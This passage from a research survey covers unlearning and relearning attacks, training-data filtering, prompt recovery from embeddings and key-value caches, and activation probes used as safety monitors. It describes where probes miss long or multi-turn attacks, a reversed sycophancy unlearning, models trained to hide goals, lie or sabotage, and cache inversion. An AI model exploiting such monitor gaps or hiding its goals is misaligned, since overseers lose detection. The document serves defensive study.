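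Their most convincing result comes from a much smaller, four-layer network that had memorised nine continuations. They trained it to imitate a second network, which had been trained on the same openings with a different random continuation each time and so had nothing to memorise. The lowest probability that the first network gave to any of the nine continuations fell from 98 per cent to 0.003 per cent. Yet a probe could still tell the openings of memorised passages from the others with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with at most 66 per cent in the second network. This difference rules out an explanation based on wording alone. The first network kept a trace of which openings had once had a fixed continuation, but that trace would not by itself give an attacker the continuation.

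### What brief retraining brings back

Relearning tests show whether the model can use what remains. In 2024, Deeb and Roger's test on independent facts recovered 88 per cent of models' pre-unlearning accuracy on knowledge from pretraining, so most of that knowledge was still in the weights. They also warned that unlearning can appear more robust when the facts come from later fine-tuning, as in TOFU. In a related result, Rupa and Andy's probe for passages memorised in pretraining did no better than chance on a string they had added to Pythia by fine-tuning.

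Many later tests are harder to interpret because they retrain the network on the forgotten content itself. In Rupa and Andy's four-layer network, a deleted secret returned after one to three steps of training on it. They did not run this test on a network that had never been trained on the secret, so the edited network could have partly learned it afresh. When they trained an edited network on other text of the same kind, the probability of the secret stayed below 0.3 per cent for all 50 steps.

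Yong and colleagues trained the unlearned image classifiers on five airplane photographs and counted how many passes over these it took to reach 90 per cent accuracy on new airplane photographs. As a baseline, they ran the same test on ten networks retrained without airplanes.

| Network | Probe accuracy on airplanes | Passes to relearn | Networks that relearned | Accuracy on other classes afterwards |
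|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 45.1% | 44–48 | 7 of 10 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 25–35 | 3 of 3 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 15–16 | 2 of 3 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 4–5 | 3 of 3 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | never | 0 of 3 | – |

For SSD and POUR-D, the unlearned network's features separate airplanes better in the probe test than a retrained network's do. In the relearning test, the unlearned network also relearns the class sooner, without losing the other classes. We would expect both results if unlearning had mainly disconnected the output layer from features that were still there.

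Probing and relearning tests can give conflicting results, as they did for SCRUB and Amnesiac. After SCRUB, the probe found no more than it did in the retrained network, yet accuracy on airplanes recovered almost at once. The speed of relearning is misleading here because accuracy on all other classes fell to zero, which would also happen if the network labeled every image an airplane. After Amnesiac unlearning, the features separated airplanes well, but none of the three networks relearned the class within the limit. A relearning test alone would have missed the information the probe could read. Relearning can also expose knowledge that no probe on the unchanged states would find, because further training changes how the model computes its states.

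Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to remove a behaviour instead of a fact. They studied two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. When a system prompt told the models to please the user, they often confirmed a user's false claim, even though they answered the same question correctly without that instruction. The researchers trained the models to acknowledge the pressure in their reasoning and then answer honestly. Deceptive answers fell from 66.6 to 1.0 per cent in QwQ and from 50.4 to 2.5 per cent in R1.

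Ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers to other questions undid most of this. An automatic check, which counts more answers as deceptive than the judged figures above, flagged 71.8 per cent of QwQ's answers and 77.7 per cent of R1's, about the same as before unlearning or higher. Testing on unrelated facts does not work here, because ten examples of flattering a user can teach a general habit. Tang and Khanna therefore gave the same ten examples to the original models. QwQ then gave in on 44 per cent of the questions it had previously answered honestly, and R1 on 31 per cent. The models evidently learned a good deal from the examples alone, but the much higher figures after unlearning suggest that the examples also revived something the unlearned models still held. The comparison is imperfect, because the original models may have been honest on the very questions where they were hardest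 to sway.

The researchers also probed models after a simpler form of unlearning, which trained them to answer under pressure exactly as they would have without it. A linear probe could still tell whether the pressure was present with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 99 per cent before. Any model that processed the prompt could be expected to retain this information. But system prompts had lost much of their influence on the models' answers. QwQ kept only 2 of 30 secrets that a system prompt had told it to keep, down from 27, and followed 74.8 per cent of harmless formatting instructions, down from 94.2 per cent.

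Testing whether the tendency to deceive had survived required a probe that could predict which questions the original model would give in on. Such a probe was barely better than chance even before unlearning, so the test was inconclusive. Tang and Khanna found that the average position of pressured prompts along one direction changed sign in a late layer after unlearning, from +176 to −171 in QwQ. They suggest that unlearning added a late correction that a few training steps could cancel. This would explain the fast relearning, but they did not test it by removing the correction directly.

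They also simulated the relearning attack during training to try to make the simpler form of unlearning withstand it. After ten retraining examples, the share of flagged answers stayed at 4.0 per cent in QwQ and 10.7 per cent in R1. With 25 examples, it rose to 85.7 per cent in QwQ and 24.3 per cent in R1. Using ten examples but tripling the learning rate raised it to 72.9 per cent in QwQ and 49.5 per cent in R1. An evaluator who had tried only the first attack would have concluded that the behaviour had been permanently removed.

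## Content filtered from training data, and deleted text whose vectors remain

Unlearned models are hard to judge because traces of the material they once learned may remain in the weights. Developers can avoid this problem by filtering the material out of the training data, but anyone who includes the filtered text in a prompt also puts it into the activations. Users' documents pose a different risk, because an operator can delete every copy of a text and still have vectors computed from it.

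### Filtering before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without texts related to biological hazards. Their filter first uses a keyword search, which takes almost no computation, to pass every document containing fewer than two terms from a blocklist. About 92 per cent of documents pass at this stage. A classifier trained partly on documents that experts had labelled is then applied to the rest, so that a harmless biology text can stay even if it mentions pathogens. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

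For the first 500 billion tokens of training, the researchers used only the first stage, the keyword search, and dropped every document it flagged (8.4 per cent). For the last 50 billion, they removed all flagged documents from one model's data (9.4 per cent) and only those that the classifier also rejected from another's (5.0 per cent). The results therefore come mainly from a crude filter that also removed harmless biology. Even so, the researchers saw no overall decline in abilities outside biology.

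The standard test with four options can overstate how much of the target knowledge a model has, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model, but not as low as models treated with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, changes a trained model's activations on hazardous text.

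The researchers then trained the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the hazardous topics, in 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining better than the circuit-broken ones, though O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can easily run thousands more, so the main obstacle is probably finding good texts to train on.

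Retraining on the target material can teach it afresh, so retraining on unrelated text is a better test of what the weights still contained. After the same amount of training on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models answered questions on the hazardous topics no better than before, while the protection from circuit breaking quickly disappeared. Articles on general subjects could hardly have taught the models the answers, so the circuit-broken models must have kept much of the knowledge, and the filtered models evidently had little to recover.

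### When the prompt supplies what the filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. The abstract's tokens produce activations like any other tokens, and attention can carry the answer from there to the last position. The model needs only the ability to read, which it learned from the rest of the training data. A model trained without any mention of Ines could say that she was born in Porto if the prompt included a letter containing that fact.

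Circuit breaking did make models worse at answering from the abstract. It disrupts activations on hazardous text even when the information comes from the prompt rather than the weights, a case filtering can't protect against. But no defence withstood retraining combined with an abstract in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is most convincing for questions like theirs, which a non-expert can easily answer from the abstract. The test did not require models to combine many documents or fill gaps between them, where a model's help might matter more. The researchers also suggest that a company could use the effect by training a model without the sensitive material and letting only trusted users connect it to a database containing that material.

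Filtering seems to work less well against tendencies than against facts. Models trained on data without toxic text did not consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be toxic without precise knowledge.

### Suppressing what the filter misses

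Filters miss some documents, and a model can also learn part of a subject from texts about related ones. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) therefore also took one step of gradient ascent on filtered-out documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The filter removed the documents most closely related to medicine, up to 20 per cent of all tokens, and the ascent steps used the most closely related quarter of these.

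To compare methods, the researchers trained each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns give the increase in loss on correct answers compared with the unfiltered model, so higher values mean less ability. Token filtering hides individual medical words instead of removing whole documents.

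| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | PubMed tokens to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU had the largest effect on medical questions before retraining, but retraining on 150,000 tokens undid it by this measure. Suppression during training took about 14 times as many tokens to undo and harmed performance on biology less. It also took 3 times as many tokens to undo as filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as many at a billion.

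A hundred thousand tokens is only about one book's worth of text, which can't replace the medical content of a fifth of the training data. Much of the catching up presumably comes from adapting to the style of PubMed papers, so the medical questions are a better test of knowledge. After a longer attack of about 16 million tokens, the suppressed model still lagged behind the filtered one on these questions, but no longer lagged behind the model with token filtering.

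Slow relearning also doesn't show that a model contains less knowledge. Gradient ascent can make medical text less probable than it would be under a model never trained on any, and some of the retraining may only reverse this. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether suppressed models contain less medical knowledge or organise it differently. In every case, the model caught up with the unfiltered one during the attack.

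### Vectors that outlast their text

Suppose a travel agency deletes the record "Ines flew to Paris on Tuesday." Its search system may still have the record's embedding, and the server that ran its chatbot may have cached or logged vectors from a conversation about the trip. What someone can recover depends on which vectors remain and what else they can access.

Elaasar and Lopes warn that organisations that store only embeddings to hold less personal data may still be keeping recoverable text. They assume an attacker who has a stolen vector, knows which model produced it and can send that model other texts, as any customer of a commercial service can. This is enough to train an inverter, which often recovers short texts word for word. Checking a guess is even easier, since someone who knows everything about the trip except the day can embed seven versions of the sentence and see which one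 matches.

When a language model writes an answer, each new token attends to the earlier positions. Attention needs two vectors from each of those positions in every layer: a key, which determines how much weight the position gets, and a value, which enters the weighted average. Servers keep both in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators almost always store this cache and move it between machines unencrypted, because encrypting many gigabytes would slow the service too much.

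The researchers assumed an attacker who has the cache and the model's weights, and tried to recover 1,000 real chatbot prompts. The simplest attack reverses the calculation. If x is the vector that enters attention and v the value,

v = Wx and so x = W⁻¹v

where W is a matrix of weights. In the first layer, x leads directly to the token. This worked almost perfectly for the original LLaMA 7B but failed completely for Llama 3.1 8B, where v has fewer numbers than x and W has no inverse. The second attack, like SIPIT, runs the model on candidate tokens and compares the results with the cache. It starts with the tokens that the model considers most likely. Once the researchers had tuned it on texts of their own, it recovered prompts from Llama 3.1 8B with a ROUGE-L score of 0.99 at the first, middle and last layers, using the cache of only one layer at a time. The first attack had failed on the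 same first-layer vectors, so the failure was no sign that the prompt had been lost.

The attack is much weaker without the right weights. The researchers tried to read the cache of a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B using the original model's weights. ROUGE-L was 0.87 at the first layer, 0.12 at the middle layer and 0.48 at the last, so their description of the attack as highly effective against fine-tuned models fits only the first layer. They recovered almost nothing when they used LLaMA 7B to read the cache of Llama 2 7B, a separately trained model. In a third attack, they loaded the complete cache into the model and appended an instruction to repeat the previous content. The average score was 0.42, enough to reveal what many prompts were about.

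An attacker who can only send prompts may still learn something if users share a cache. *CachePrune* (2026) explains that a prompt gets a faster response if it begins like one already in the cache, so response times can confirm a guess about another user's text. Luo, Shao and colleagues consider this impractical because common systems cache tokens in blocks of 16, and an attacker has to guess a whole block at once. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ possible blocks. That count assumes the text could be anything, but if the prompt is a standard form and only the weekday of a flight is unknown, the attacker has just seven possibilities to try.

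Logs of hidden states carry a similar risk. Dong and colleagues consider an outside auditor, who could secretly store the states and reconstruct the input text from them later. Without the model's weights, the auditor would need an inverter trained on the states of other texts. Such an inverter reached a token F1 of 81.6 on inputs of about 1,000 tokens. A monitor that stored only its verdicts would avoid this risk.

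| What remains | What the reader also needs | What the reader can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of a text | Queries to the embedding model | Short texts often exactly, longer ones in large part |
| Cache or hidden states at every position | The model's weights | Nearly the whole prompt |
| Hidden states at every position | Queries that return states for other texts | Much of a prompt similar to the inverter's training data |
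| Cache still in use on a shared server | Ordinary use of the service | Confirmation of a guess |
| Any of these vectors | Nothing | No text, with the methods described here |

Operators who need to keep the vectors can try to make them unreadable. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) use training to reduce the mutual information between the prompt and the activations a device sends to a server. They report that this cuts attack success by up to 35 per cent compared with existing defences, though many prompts may still be exposed. Luo, Shao and colleagues instead multiply the cache by secret matrices and shuffle the positions within each block. The model can undo this without loss, but all of their own attacks on the protected cache returned only noise. Destroying the matrices might also serve as a form of deletion, because leftover copies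 of the cache would presumably be useless without them.

### Which of these numbers are personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand the erasure of personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) claims in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that model weights contain no such data. It gives the example of a fictional Mia Müller, whose name a model processes as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The authority argues that the weights record only how often such fragments occur together and don't refer to any particular person. It concludes that people can demand access to or erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model itself. The Danish authority took a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical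 report.

One objection is that models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, as Pythia-70M does with the opening of a software licence. The Hamburg authority acknowledges this but replies that extracting personal details usually takes a targeted attack, and that confirming the result requires the original data. European case law counts only lawful means of identification that don't require disproportionate effort. The dispute is partly about how hard extraction is, so attacks that require less effort would weaken the authority's position.

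Nikolaou and colleagues want hidden states to have the same protection as prompts, but they do not dispute the conclusion about weights. One of the HmbBfDI's own arguments supports their position on hidden states. The authority denies that a model's learned token vectors, which it calls embeddings, resemble encrypted text, because encryption gives each plaintext its own ciphertext and a key restores the plaintext completely, while no key restores the training data. Hidden states do resemble encrypted text in these respects, because different prompts almost always produce different states, and anyone with the states at every position can use the weights as a key to recover the prompt.

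Whether the same vectors count as personal data may also depend on who holds them. The authority explains that a library card number is personal data for someone with access to the library's records. By analogy, a cache would be personal data for the company that runs the model, since it has the weights, but perhaps not for someone who finds a discarded disk and doesn't know which model produced its contents.

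Later statements by German regulators emphasize more strongly what models can reveal. In July 2025, the federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models by stating that they can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), published in October by the conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, covers systems that search a database and add the relevant passages to a prompt. It leaves open whether a language model is itself personal data, but either way people have rights of access, correction and erasure over personal data in the prompt, the output, the source documents and the vector database.

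The guidance also distinguishes between knowledge stored in the model and input. Passages added to a prompt don't change the model, and operators can find and delete their database entries, whereas deletion inside language models remains largely unsolved. The conference is stricter on unlawfully trained models than the Hamburg authority, which held that violations during training don't affect whether others may use the model. Citing a 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the conference says that such a model remains unlawfully trained and that its lawful use must meet high requirements.

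The DSK describes databases that store each vector with its passage or a link to it, and tells operators how to delete both the entries and the source documents. It does not separately address vectors whose text has already been deleted. If the library card is the right comparison, the answer depends on how easily the holder can trace the vector back to the person. If the embedding comes from a commercial model, anyone with an account can at least test guesses about the text, and for short texts a trained inverter can often recover the name.

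## What classifiers on activations can detect

A monitoring probe only has to answer one yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack, whereas an inverter has to recover the whole text from the activations. But the probe can still miss something that the activations clearly contain, because it has to reduce the activations of a long conversation to a single score and is trained on examples that may differ from the conversations it later scores.

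### From activations to an alarm

A probe can read one layer or several. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used a layer from the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joined the activations from all layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and found that more attacks got past the probe when it read fewer layers.

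In principle the last-token state could be enough, since attention gives it access to the whole prompt. But of the six designs that McKenzie and colleagues compared, the one that scored only the last token consistently did poorly. Most monitors therefore score every token, for instance with

sⱼ = w · hⱼ + b

where hⱼ is the activation at position j, and then combine the scores.

The simplest way to combine a probe's token scores into one score for a conversation is to average them. If one token in a conversation of 10,000 scores 5 higher than the rest, the average rises by 5/10,000, or 0.0005, which is too small to cross any practical threshold. The activation at that token still contains the evidence, and the probe gives it a high score, but averaging hides it.

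Taking the maximum preserves the full difference of 5, but a single harmless token with a high score can then cause a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring that high, independently of the others. The chance of a false alarm is then 0.1 per cent for a harmless text of 100 tokens, 9.5 per cent for 10,000 tokens, and almost 100 per cent for 900,000 tokens.

A compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. With ten tokens per window, an isolated peak of 5 raises the highest average by only 0.5, while ten suspicious tokens in a row raise it by the full 5. An attention probe instead learns a vector q and weights each token in proportion to exp(q · hⱼ). If q · hⱼ is 5 higher for one token than for the others, that token gets 148 times the weight of any other. This is still only 1.5 per cent of the total weight among 10,000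 tokens, and 0.02 per cent among 900,000.

Finally, the classifier raises an alarm if the combined score exceeds a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on separate validation data. Because attacks are rare, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They gave false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity less weight than either. An alarm can block the answer, trigger a classifier that uses more compute, or alert a human reviewer.

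### The Gemini probes on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, which they made by attaching whole code repositories to requests. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares some of the probes with Gemini models given the same prompts and instructed to look for attacks. All figures are percentages.

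| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 | 38.1 |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
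| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

The linear probe that averaged its scores missed almost every long attack, and the one that summed maxima flagged most harmless prompts. The attention probe also failed on long attacks until the researchers trained it on long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive. A probe that applied attention within short windows worked nearly as well when trained only on short prompts, so it could evidently detect the harmful request in a long prompt's activations once pooling no longer diluted it.

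Attacks that build up over several turns were harder to detect. The windowed probe missed 26 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for Flash. By Kramár and colleagues' own weighted error, one version of this probe beat only Flash Lite, although they write that it outperforms all the language models. The probes' main advantage is their cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower. When the researchers sent Flash only the 8 per cent of prompts for which the probe's score was least conclusive, the error was lower than for either monitor alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since put probes based on this work into production versions of Gemini.

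### A cheap filter before an expensive one

Anthropic's system checks the model's answers as well as the prompts, so the probe has to keep scoring while the model writes. The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but an exchange that ends harmfully may begin with harmless text, which the probe should not learn to flag. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the positions that the probe already scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one high score would not be enough to flag an exchange. In use, a running average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number.

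They estimate that such a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

An alarm from the probe doesn't block anything by itself. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a text classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two scores, z, as

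z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

and refused only if the result was high enough. This happened in 0.05 per cent of cases, or fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that the probe had passed on. In 1,736 hours of attempts to break the system, testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight of their target questions.

These results are for the combined system. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two together did much better than either alone. Their errors were also less alike than those of two text classifiers, which suggests that the probe detects something different. But the probe used the activations of Sonnet 4, which is different from and presumably larger than the models the text classifiers used, and this might explain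 why the errors were less alike.

McKenzie and colleagues built a probe to detect the broader category of high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which a bad answer could do significant harm. They trained it on invented examples and report an average AUROC above 0.91 on six other datasets. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes case scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so guessing would give 0.5. With a threshold that allowed 1 per cent false alarms, however, the probe caught only 43 per cent of high-stakes cases, compared with 55 per cent for the best language model.

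If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, a million conversations would produce 430 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. That many false alarms would be unacceptable if each one blocked a user, but may be tolerable if an alarm only triggers a second check. Attackers can also defeat a probe by optimising their inputs against it, which is another reason to use it as only one of several defences.

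### What reading the text would have shown

Because activations encode the input, a probe might succeed just by recognising the input's topic or wording. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that, by the data processing inequality, a reader with unlimited computing power and everything the model has read learns nothing more from its activations. Real monitors have limited computing power, so activations may still add information they can use. Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads the same text tests whether they do.

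Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, compared probes with a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases. Both had to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were over 98 per cent accurate on data like their training data. The simple classifier scored between 84 and 100 per cent, and usually above 95.

The researchers then replaced only the harmful part of each request, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these harmless requests correctly. When the researchers rephrased the same requests, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent, so the probes had evidently been responding to the form of the question. The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a Python process.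 McKenzie and colleagues had tried to remove such cues from their training data, but their probe rated a question about using an emergency exit as high-stakes until they deleted the word "emergency".

Wang and colleagues conclude that probing mainly captures shallow patterns. This may reflect their training data rather than a limit of the activations, which almost certainly differ between "bomb" and "bread". The harmless examples were general instructions and questions, so the probes never had to learn the difference between two requests with the same form. Kramár and colleagues did include harmless cybersecurity questions in training, and their windowed probe gave false alarms on only 6.7 per cent of new ones, compared with 14.1 per cent for Flash.

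Matched pairs can also show what a probe with a nearly perfect score is detecting. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can operate websites from screenshots. The probe was meant to detect banners containing malicious instructions to the model. It separated pages with such banners from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998, and did equally well when the banners contained scrambled text instead. Its AUROC for telling malicious banners from scrambled ones was 0.489, no better than guessing.

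For banners with harmless instructions, such as a request to click something, the figure was 0.718, so the probe may have picked up some of the meaning too. The test used only 20 browsing sessions and five harmless instructions. When malicious instructions were hidden in a page's text rather than shown on screen, the probe reached only 0.71 to 0.77, while a classifier given four simple numbers, including how much longer the prompt had become, was perfect. That classifier could not work in practice, because nobody would know how long the prompt would have been without the instructions, but its perfect score shows that the test was too easy to prove anything about meaning.

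Gao measured how much activations add to a text monitor at a fixed threshold. On the high-stakes data, a word-based monitor caught 38 per cent of cases at a threshold meant to allow at most 5 per cent false alarms, and adding activations raised this to 64 per cent. In a second test, the monitors predicted whether Llama 3.2 3B would refuse a request. The text monitor was stronger here because it included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model, and the gain from activations was smaller, from 61 to 72 per cent. In a third test, with agents, adding activations didn't help.

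### Why a good ranking can make a bad alarm

The agents in that third test used tools to complete tasks, and some of the material they read contained planted instructions. Gao used the activations of Qwen2.5 7B just after it received such an instruction to try to predict whether the model would follow it. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task.

One probe ranked the individual attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.92. Gao had set its threshold beforehand on other cases, aiming for 5 per cent false alarms. But at that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once. The main probe, which read only the last-token state, caught two of them.

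A classifier with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks at a strict threshold, because AUROC averages over all pairs of harmless and attack cases, while the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring harmless cases. If 6 per cent of harmless cases scored higher than every attack and the rest scored lower, the AUROC would be 0.94, but any threshold that limited false alarms to 5 per cent of harmless cases would miss every attack.

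False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. If each harmless attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, a task with ten attempts has a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of raising at least one. An operator who has to review every task with an alarm would therefore have far more work than if only 5 per cent of harmless tasks raised one. Gao set thresholds for whole cases to avoid this, but the thresholds did not carry over to new cases. Those set for a 10 per cent false alarm rate produced 18.7 per cent with the main probe and 20 per cent with the text monitor, so the failure isn't specific to activations.

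Setting a strict threshold also requires a minimum amount of data. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The probability that more than 5 per cent of all harmless cases score above it is at most 0.95ᵐ, because all m cases would have to come from the lower-scoring remainder. This bound falls below 5 per cent only when m is at least 59. In a fourth test, on agents that use a web browser, Gao had only 23 such cases and therefore set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

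The agent tests are small. The 38 positive cases fell short of the 40 Gao had specified in advance, both tests used the same model, and the results changed considerably with the number of attempts per case. These tests are too limited to show that probes on agents generally fail, but they do give reason not to rely on AUROC alone as evidence that a probe works.

### Content, inference and intention

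The evidence is strongest for detecting content in the input. The Gemini and Anthropic monitors detect attacks in realistic tests with very little compute, even if they partly rely on wording. For this purpose, a probe only has to find what a reader of the text could find, but with less compute, and the comparisons with language models show that it often can.

It is harder to establish that classifiers can detect what the model infers from the input or is about to do with it. The refusal test is fairly good evidence, because the probe used activations from before the model had written anything, and activations still helped when Gao counted only requests that did not occur in the training data. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested probes on a model's decision whether to intervene. Before the model reasoned in writing, the probes were only slightly better than a classifier that used the words of the prompt,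 but afterwards they were much better. This suggests that the decision forms during the reasoning. But the text classifier had only the prompt, so a classifier that was also given the written reasoning might have found the same information there.

A model's output can also be more informative than its activations. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to predict which trivia questions seven small models would get wrong. For most of the models, the probability the model gave its own answer predicted errors better than a probe did, although the probe could give a warning before the first word of the answer. Shifting activations along the direction the probe had found did not correct any wrong answers. The direction may therefore correlate with errors without causing them, though the researchers tried only a simple intervention at one layer and one position.

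Evidence about intention is the weakest, partly because it is hard to know what a model intends. Most studies test for lies instead (statements that the model takes to be false). In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked in the models' written reasoning that they knew what they were hiding. Two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had a balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 (0.5 is guessing) when a prompt told ordinary models to lie. Their accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible there.

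Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code of an influential earlier deception probe. Correcting it reduced the share of lies the probe caught, at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, from 96 to 73 per cent. Deception may have no single signal. Among 2,000 probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the design of the system prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and probes matched to a particular type of deception had more potential than a universal probe.

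Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results with a larger probe and about 153,000 training transcripts. The probe is a small transformer that reads six layers. After an answer, the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". They tested it on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the earlier study. The AUROC for telling false denials from honest ones was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, and the lowest of the eight was 0.63. AUROC is a different measure from balanced accuracy, and the test was easier in one respect because the researchers kept only lies that were recognisable from the model's reasoning.

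In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal in transcripts of the same form, but only one of them had it. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. This is the clearest case in which activations provide information that the text doesn't. It is consistent with Gao's limit, which assumes a fixed model, because the two models here have different weights and a reader of the text can't tell which one wrote it. But detecting the difference may not require activations. Across the eight models, the probabilities that the model gave to the two replies had a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the probe's 0.908.

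Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested agents instructed to complete a secret task alongside their official one. For the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a language model that read the agent's actions, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The researchers set the thresholds for that rate on the test data, which Gao's results suggest is optimistic. The probe may also have had an advantage because activations can carry instructions from the system prompt, while the language model saw neither the system prompt nor the agent's reasoning. However, recognising the secret instruction would not have been enough for a perfect score, because steps before the sabotage began counted as harmless.

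A probe for lies can detect a hidden goal only if the model treats its denial of that goal as false when making it. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers but behave normally with users of a free version. With business customers, the probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials, with a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. With free users, it flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials, although the weights were identical and still contained whatever produced the promotion.

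## What translating activations into text reveals

A probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect. An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model would rather have a description of what an activation contains. A verbalizer is a language model that writes such descriptions. Like the decoder in Rep2Text, it can write convincing text from a vector that contains very little information, so some of its description may come from its own training rather than from the activation. Even a correct description may only repeat the input, which the auditor can already read.

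### Putting an activation into another model

The simplest method, Patchscopes (2024), needs no training. Suppose a model has processed "Ines flew to Paris", and we want to know what the vector at "Paris" contains. We give the prompt "The currency of x is" to a second model, usually a copy of the first, and replace its vector at x with the one from "Paris". If the second model continues with "euro", the vector evidently identified a place that uses the euro. If the two models belong to different families, we first have to learn a linear map to convert the vectors.

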